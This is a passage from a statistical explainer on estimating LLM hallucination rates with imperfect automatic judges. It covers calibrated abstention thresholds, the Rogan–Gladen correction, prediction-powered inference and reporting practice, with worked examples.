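They replace the first two terms with upper confidence limits and the last with a lower one. For 4 false mismatches in 100 responses, the 95% lower limit is 1.4%, so the bound falls by 1.4 percentage points. They also try several caps on the share of false matches and keep the one that gives the lowest bound, since a strict cap can raise the bound more by adding false mismatches than it lowers it by removing false matches.

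The method needs fewer human labels because it can measure the error rate on responses that no person has checked. In the main experiments, the target was 98% confidence that at most 25% of answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 73.3% of the questions from Natural Questions, and Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answered 31.7%. With a version of the method that used only human labels, they answered 75.4% and 29.6%. That version needed a third more human labels, a modest difference. The true error rates were well below 25%, especially for Alpaca, so the models declined more questions than the target required.

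The guarantee applies to errors as the human labellers defined them. One response in the paper gives a film's release date as "2008" when the reference is "December 25, 2008". The paper counts it as correct, although its own definition requires a correct response to entail the reference, and a year doesn't entail a full date.

### Calibration without human verdicts

Overman and colleagues suggested setting β and λ together on a single set of questions and reference answers. They use the usual hallucination loss. Raising λ can reduce this loss by making the model decline more questions, and lowering β can reduce it by making the match function accept more responses. Their procedure considers the pairs that bring the loss below α and picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of the two adjustments.

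This loss uses no human verdicts, so the procedure has the same flaw as the printed rule for β. It can lower β until everything matches, which brings the loss to zero without declining any question. The weights determine how far it lowers β, and nothing in the method ties them to whether answers are true. The guarantee covers the measured risk under whatever match function the procedure selects. Adding human verdicts would fix this, but the researcher could then use them to set λ directly and wouldn't need β.

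A similar gap appears in work on LLM judges that grade answers without a reference. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the judge give a verdict from its own knowledge if it is confident enough. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again, and declines if it is still uncertain. The paper sets both confidence thresholds so that, with high probability, at most a share α of the verdicts the judge gives are wrong.

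Setting the thresholds requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. The method as described calls for human labels, but the experiments take labels from exact match, from token F1 with a threshold of 0.5, or from a language model that compares the answer with the reference. If exact match rejects a correct paraphrase and the judge accepts it, the judge's correct verdict counts as an error. A guarantee about the truth would need an extra margin for label errors, covering both false matches and false mismatches, because the judge can be wrong in either direction.

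Badshah and colleagues also search over many pairs of thresholds and keep the one that lets the judge grade the most answers. Their proof covers a pair chosen in advance, so for the search they report a more cautious version that divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of pairs. The single-threshold search for β doesn't need this correction because the number of false matches moves in only one direction as the threshold rises.

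### When the model or the questions change

Every guarantee in this section assumes that new responses resemble the checked ones. This assumption can fail badly for a match threshold. In the hand-checked samples from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, recall with a threshold of 0.5 made no mistakes on TriviaQA but 13 in 100 on Temporal Sequences, although the same model wrote both sets of responses. A researcher who relied on the TriviaQA check would have added a margin of 1 point for Temporal Sequences, where the sample supports a margin no smaller than 13.9 points.

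Kotte tested abstention thresholds in the same situation, setting them on one dataset and using them on another. One transfer was from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, and the others were between datasets for finding names in text. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given, and the thresholds missed it in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 of 16 cases, at all seven adjustment speeds tested. These tests were hard because the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions, so by the formula above, they had to decline at least 33% to 82% of them to meet the target.

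Adjusting the threshold helped when the change was milder. Kotte split datasets by their original order, which in one of them roughly follows publication date, and set the threshold on the earlier part. The fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 cases, and the adjusted one missed it in 1.

One method met the target in all 16 transfers. It keeps a running statistical test and lets the model answer only while the evidence shows the risk is low enough. However, it needs to be told whether each response was right, even when the model declined the question. Kotte proves that a method that gets this feedback only for answered questions can't guarantee the target under arbitrary changes unless it declines everything. For a match threshold, human raters have to provide the feedback, so a new model or dataset needs a new hand-checked sample.

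## Correcting a measured error rate with a labelled sample

A calibrated threshold gives only an upper limit on the true error rate. To estimate the rate itself, researchers can use the labelled sample to measure the match function's error rates a and b, then remove their effect from the measured rate. Alternatively, they can start from the error rate the raters found in the sample and adjust it using the match function's outputs on a larger test.

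### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

The measured error rate is ẽ = b + Je, where J = 1 − a − b. Solving for e gives

e = (ẽ − b) / (1 − a − b)

For a measured rate of 9.25%, with a at 10% and b at 5%, the corrected rate is (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5%, the true rate in the earlier example. Subtracting b removes the error rate that would be measured even if the true rate were zero, and dividing by J restores differences between rates to their true size.

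Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it for screening tests in 1978. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges and write it in terms of accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the failure-rate version shown above, in different symbols.

The formula cannot be used when J is 0. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a test with a J of 0 is as likely to give a positive result for a true case as for anyone else. The measured rate then equals b whatever the true rate is.

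The estimate can also be negative, because chance can push the measured rate below b. A measured rate of 4% with a b of 5% gives −1.2%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 surveys, say that this happens often. A common fix is to replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this after using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so any measured share below 3.2% became zero. A corrected hallucination rate of zero doesn't show that the model is never wrong, and the upper end of its interval is more informative.

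### Estimating a and b

Suppose an LLM judge grades 2,000 responses and marks 500 (25%) as wrong. Researchers draw another 200 responses at random from the same source, and both the raters and the judge grade them.

| | Raters: wrong | Raters: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Judge: right | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The judge accepted 4 of the 40 wrong responses, so a is 10%, and rejected 8 of the 160 right ones, so b is 5%. The corrected error rate is (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 23.5%.

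The labelled sample must be graded by the same procedure as the test. Fujikawa and Sato's b for GPT-5 mini was 8.5% without the disputed responses but could have been as high as 20.4% with them. For a measured error rate of 20%, the first value gives a corrected rate of 12.7% and the second gives a rate slightly below zero. A researcher who used the 8.5% without discarding disputed responses from the test could be wrong by more than 12 percentage points.

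A judge that also recognises refusals has more than two error rates. Lee and colleagues extend the correction to any number of grades, using a table of how often the judge gives each grade to responses of each true grade. In a simulation with six grades, 1,000 items and 200 labels, the judge put an average of 312 items in a grade that should have had 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. But the standard errors of the corrected counts were roughly two to five times those of the raw counts, because the correction estimated many more error rates from the same 200 labels.

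### Three sources of uncertainty

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from three estimates: the measured rate ẽ, the false match rate a and the false mismatch rate b. Let n be the number of test responses, and let m_w and m_r be the numbers of labelled responses that the raters found wrong and right. The variance is approximately

[ẽ(1 − ẽ)/n + e²a(1 − a)/m_w + (1 − e)²b(1 − b)/m_r] / J²

In the example, 24% of the variance comes from the measured rate, 32% from a and 44% from b. The 95% margin is 4.6 points. Running the judge on more responses reduces only the measured rate's contribution, so the margin would still be 4.0 points even with unlimited responses.

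For a model that is rarely wrong, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from b. Suppose the true rate is 5%, the test has 10,000 responses, and the labelled sample has 10 wrong responses and 190 right ones. With the same a and b, the corrected rate is 5.0% ± 3.7 points, and b accounts for 88% of the variance.

Dividing by J magnifies each of these errors. If ẽ is off by one point, the corrected rate is off by 1/J points, which is 1.2 points when J is 0.85, 2 points when J is 0.5 and 10 points when J is 0.1. If b is off by one point, the corrected rate is off by (1 − e)/J points. The standard error therefore grows as 1/J and the variance as 1/J².

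### Intervals and the choice of labels

Several older confidence intervals for this estimate treat a and b as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows a and b to be estimated, but according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. It adds one mistake and one correct verdict to the counts used to estimate a, and does the same for b. It also adds about two verdicts of each kind to the test, and slightly shifts the centre of the interval. The adjustment matters most when the match function makes no mistakes in the sample. In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact match accepted none of 26 wrong answers, so the plain formula would treat a as zero with no uncertainty. The adjustment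 makes a 1/28, or 3.6%.

In the example with 2,000 test responses, the adjusted interval runs from 19.0% to 28.8%. In the simulations described earlier, Lee and colleagues' interval, computed from 200 labels, contained the true accuracy in close to 95% of repetitions at every level of accuracy.

Resampling is another way to get an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled its 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's two error rates and recalculating the corrected share. Drawing whole papers accounts for any resemblance between pairs from the same paper. The same approach would suit a hallucination test with several questions about each article.

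A useful interval can require many labels. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 are enough for an interval shorter than 10 points when a judge with an a of 30% and a b of 10% accepts 30% of a very large test. This case is unusual because the judge would accept 30% of the responses even if all of them were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval is cut off on one side. Even so, with 100 right and 100 wrong labelled responses, their formula gives an interval from 0% to 13%, and it takes about 360 labels to get below 10 points. If the judge instead accepts 70% of the responses, the corrected accuracy is 67% and the formula requires about 550 labels.

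Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between wrong and right responses. When a and b are small, the interval is shortest if

m_w / m_r ≈ ẽ/(1 − ẽ) × √(a/b)

The researcher first labels about ten wrong responses and ten right ones to roughly estimate a and b, then uses the formula to allocate the remaining labels. If the measured rate is 9.25%, a is 10% and b is 5%, the researcher labels 25 wrong responses and 175 right ones, out of a total of 200. With 10,000 test responses, this gives a margin of 3.7 points, instead of the 4.8 points from an equal split.

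But a simple random sample, with about 10 wrong and 190 right responses, gives the same margin here, 3.7 points. The rule uses the measured rate in place of the true one, which works poorly when most of the rejected responses are right. It is also hard to follow, since nobody knows which responses are wrong until a person has read them. Finding 25 wrong responses at a true rate of 5% means reading about 500. Researchers can't save time by picking only from the responses that the judge rejected, because they would miss the wrong responses that it accepted and so underestimate a.

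### When human labels alone do better

The raters' verdicts alone give an estimate of the true error rate. In the example, the raters found 40 of 200 responses wrong, which is 20% with a margin of 5.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, which also uses the judge's verdicts, had a slightly smaller margin of 4.6 points.

It doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues compared the two estimates for the same number of human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts. With a large enough labelled sample, the correction has the lower variance only if

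e(1 − e) ≥ [e a(1 − a) + (1 − e) b(1 − b)] / J²

If a and b are equal, the corrected rate can have a smaller margin than the human labels alone only when both are below about 14.6%. When a is 10% and b is 5%, it has a smaller margin for true error rates between about 8% and 87%. The model with a true rate of 5% is outside this range, so its margin is 3.0 points with 200 human labels alone and 3.7 points after correction, even though the correction uses 10,000 additional verdicts.

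Judges used for hallucination tests vary widely by this standard. With the judging error rates Fujikawa and Sato measured for GPT-5 mini, the correction beats human labels alone when the true error rate is above about 9%. With the same model's judging error rates under Valjakka and colleagues' factual prompt, it does so only when the true error rate is between about 33% and 60%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a harder task, predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On another set of preferences, GPT-4.1 mini met it.

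### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels. In the example, the raters marked 20% of the labelled sample as wrong. The judge marked 22% of the same sample and 25% of the test as wrong, so the test's error rate appears to be 3 points higher than the sample's. PPI adds these 3 points to the raters' 20% and gets 23%.

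A refined version, PPI++, adds only part of the difference:

estimate = e_L + λ(ẽ − ẽ_L)

Here e_L is the raters' error rate on the labelled sample, ẽ_L is the judge's error rate on that sample, and ẽ is the judge's error rate on the test. The weight λ controls how far the estimate follows the judge. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on noisy LLM judges, give the value that minimises the variance. For m labelled responses and n test responses, it is

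λ = n/(n + m) × e(1 − e)J / [ẽ(1 − ẽ)]

With the rates from the labelled sample, λ is 0.72, and the estimate is 20% + 0.72 × 3 points = 22.2%. A weight below 1 makes sense because the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance.

Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the same form, with λ = 1/J, so all the methods can go in one table. In the example, 1/J is 1.18, which again gives 20% + 1.18 × 3 points = 23.5%.

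| Method | λ | Estimated error rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 20.0% | 5.5 |
| PPI++ | 0.72 | 22.2% | 3.5 |
| PPI | 1 | 23.0% | 3.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 23.5% | 4.6 |
| Judge alone, uncorrected | – | 25.0% | 1.9 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin because that margin ignores the judge's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also derive an estimator from the theory of efficient influence functions, which identifies the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. For a judge with two verdicts, the estimator takes the share of labelled responses that were wrong under each verdict and applies it to all responses with that verdict. Of the 44 labelled responses that the judge rejected, 36 (82%) were wrong, and of the 156 that it accepted, 4 (2.6%) were wrong. The judge rejected 544 of all 2,200 responses and accepted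 1,656, so the estimate is about 488 wrong responses, or 22.2%, the same as with PPI++. If the judge returns a score from 0 to 10 instead, the estimator can use a separate share for each score and can then be more precise than PPI++, which has only one weight.

It has been proved that, in large samples, PPI++ reaches the minimum variance for two-verdict judges, and that even plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The next table converts these differences in variance into numbers of human labels. It uses the large-sample formulas and assumes unlimited judge verdicts and a random labelled sample.

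| a | b | True error rate | Width of 95% interval (points) | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 10 | 250 | 120 | 80 |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5 | 290 | 420 | 170 |
| 30% | 10% | 33% | 10 | 340 | 550 | 210 |

PPI++ needs the fewest labels in every row. When the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and PPI++ becomes the human estimate, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate divides by a number close to zero.

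Chen and colleagues tested both methods on real preferences between pairs of chatbots, using 41 to 49 human labels per pair and weak judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. However, the usual formula gives an interval of about 25 points for the human labels alone, so judges this weak added little or no precision.

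### A shift between the labelled sample and the test

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimate despite its higher variance, because researchers often collect labels in advance and then apply them to later tests with a different true error rate. If the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is right, a and b stay the same and the correction still works.

PPI doesn't have this property. When the true rate changes, the judge's rate changes by only J times as much, so PPI and PPI++ recover only a share λJ of the change. Rogan–Gladen uses λ = 1/J, so it recovers all of it. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the judge's a was 30%, its b was 10%, and the true accuracy on the test was 50%. By the formula, PPI would estimate that accuracy as 40% if the labelled sample were only 25% accurate.

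Shifts of this size are realistic. In Valjakka and colleagues' labelled data, the hallucination rate was 30.3% on TriviaQA and 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Suppose a researcher labels TriviaQA responses, tests on HotpotQA, and uses a judge for which a is 10% and b is 5% on both datasets. With large samples, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 72.3%, PPI gives 66.0% and PPI++ gives 60.4%. The uncorrected rate, 66.5%, is closer to the true rate than either PPI estimate.

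Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are chosen at random, so their results don't contradict Lee and colleagues'. The choice of method depends on which assumption holds. If researchers draw the labelled sample at random from the test itself, Chen and colleagues' assumption holds by design, and PPI++ is the better choice. If the labels come from another dataset, Rogan–Gladen can handle a different true rate, but only if a and b are the same in both datasets.

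The values of a and b often don't carry over to a new test. Under the factual prompt, for example, GPT-5 mini's b was nearly four times as high for one model as for another. Lee and colleagues suggest sorting responses into groups, such as short and long ones, and estimating a and b separately in each. This requires enough labels in every group and handles only the differences the researcher thought of. A researcher can check directly whether a and b carry over by labelling some responses from the new test, and can then use those labels in PPI++.

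### Sharing a and b between models

Researchers who use the Rogan–Gladen estimate to compare several models can label fewer responses by estimating a and b from one model's responses and reusing them for all the others. Fiedler calls this shared calibration and shows how it can fail.

If b and J are the same for both models, b cancels and the corrected gap between the models is the measured gap divided by J. When J is positive, the correction makes the gap larger without changing which model looks better. So if the judge has put the models in the wrong order, the corrected gap is further from the true gap than the measured one.

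This happened on the biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where both judges had reversed the order of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler used a third of the 717 questions as the labelled sample and the rest as the test set. Mistral Large's J was 0.382 on Qwen's responses but only 0.094 on Gemma 3's. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The true lead was 4.8 points.

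| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's a and b for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own a and b | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared version | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
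| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

With Mistral Large, the shared correction increased Qwen's false lead from 12.7 to 33.0 points. It also raised Gemma 3's estimated error rate from 30.1% to 75.6%, although the true rate was 23.4%. Using separate values of a and b for each model removed the false certainty, but dividing by a J of 0.094 left an interval more than 100 points wide.

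PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma 3's lead, and three of its four intervals exclude the true value. This is probably because the labelled questions were an unlucky draw. With judges this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so its estimates reflect any chance difference between the labelled questions and the test.

Judges that compare responses with a reference have an easier task, but correcting one model's error rate with another model's a and b can still make the estimate worse. In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5 mini with the factual prompt measured an error rate of 53.7% for Mistral-7B, close to the true 51.0%. Correcting it with the a and b from Gemma-2-9B's responses gives 63.1%. The true gap between the two models was 13 points. The measured gap was 19, and the shared correction widens it to 25.

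The size of the error follows from the identity. If model A has error rates a_A and b_A and the researcher corrects its score with a_B and b_B from model B, the corrected rate is too high by

[(1 − e_A)(b_A − b_B) − e_A(a_A − a_B)] / J_B

For a model that is rarely wrong, a difference in b shifts the corrected rate by roughly that difference divided by J. With a J of 0.85, a difference of 4 points in b adds nearly 5 points to the corrected rate, which is more than many published gaps between models.

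Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and the difference in J between models before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, both clearly indicated a problem. With Mistral Large, the difference was −0.289, with an interval from −0.456 to −0.125. But the second check can miss a problem. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large and 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded zero. The check also requires labelled responses from every model, so sharing a correction avoids less labelling than it otherwise would.

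Estimating separate error rates for each model doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred them, using 10% of the human labels for the correction. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores matched the human ranking exactly in none of 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected scores matched it in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores matched it in 86 splits and the corrected scores in only 46, because a and b were too uncertain. With 40% of the labels used for the correction, the corrected scores matched it in 75 splits and the raw scores in 61.

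### What a report should state

Lee and colleagues ask for an interval that covers uncertainty from both the test and the labelled sample. Fiedler gives a longer checklist for results from LLM judges. Applied to hallucination rates, their advice is to state:

- whether the rate is raw or corrected, and by which method
- whether the aim is to estimate one model's rate or to compare models
- how many responses people labelled, and whether the labels come from each model or from only one
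- the values of a, b and J, with confidence intervals
- a confidence interval for the error rate, and which sources of chance it covers
- for a comparison, the difference in J between the models, with its own interval

For comparisons between models, Fiedler also advises keeping the models' responses to the same question together when resampling. If J is low or differs greatly between models, the report should make a weaker claim rather than switch to whichever estimator gives the most favourable result.

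For the example with 2,000 test responses, a report could read: "The judge marked 25.0% of 2,000 responses as wrong. People checked 200 more responses from the same model, drawn at random from the same source. The judge accepted 4 of the 40 they found wrong and rejected 8 of the 160 they found right (J = 0.85). The corrected error rate, using PPI++, is 22.2%, with a 95% interval of 18.7% to 25.6% that accounts for sampling error in both the test and labelled responses." A full report would add intervals for a, b and J. Readers can use the counts to calculate these intervals or apply a different correction.
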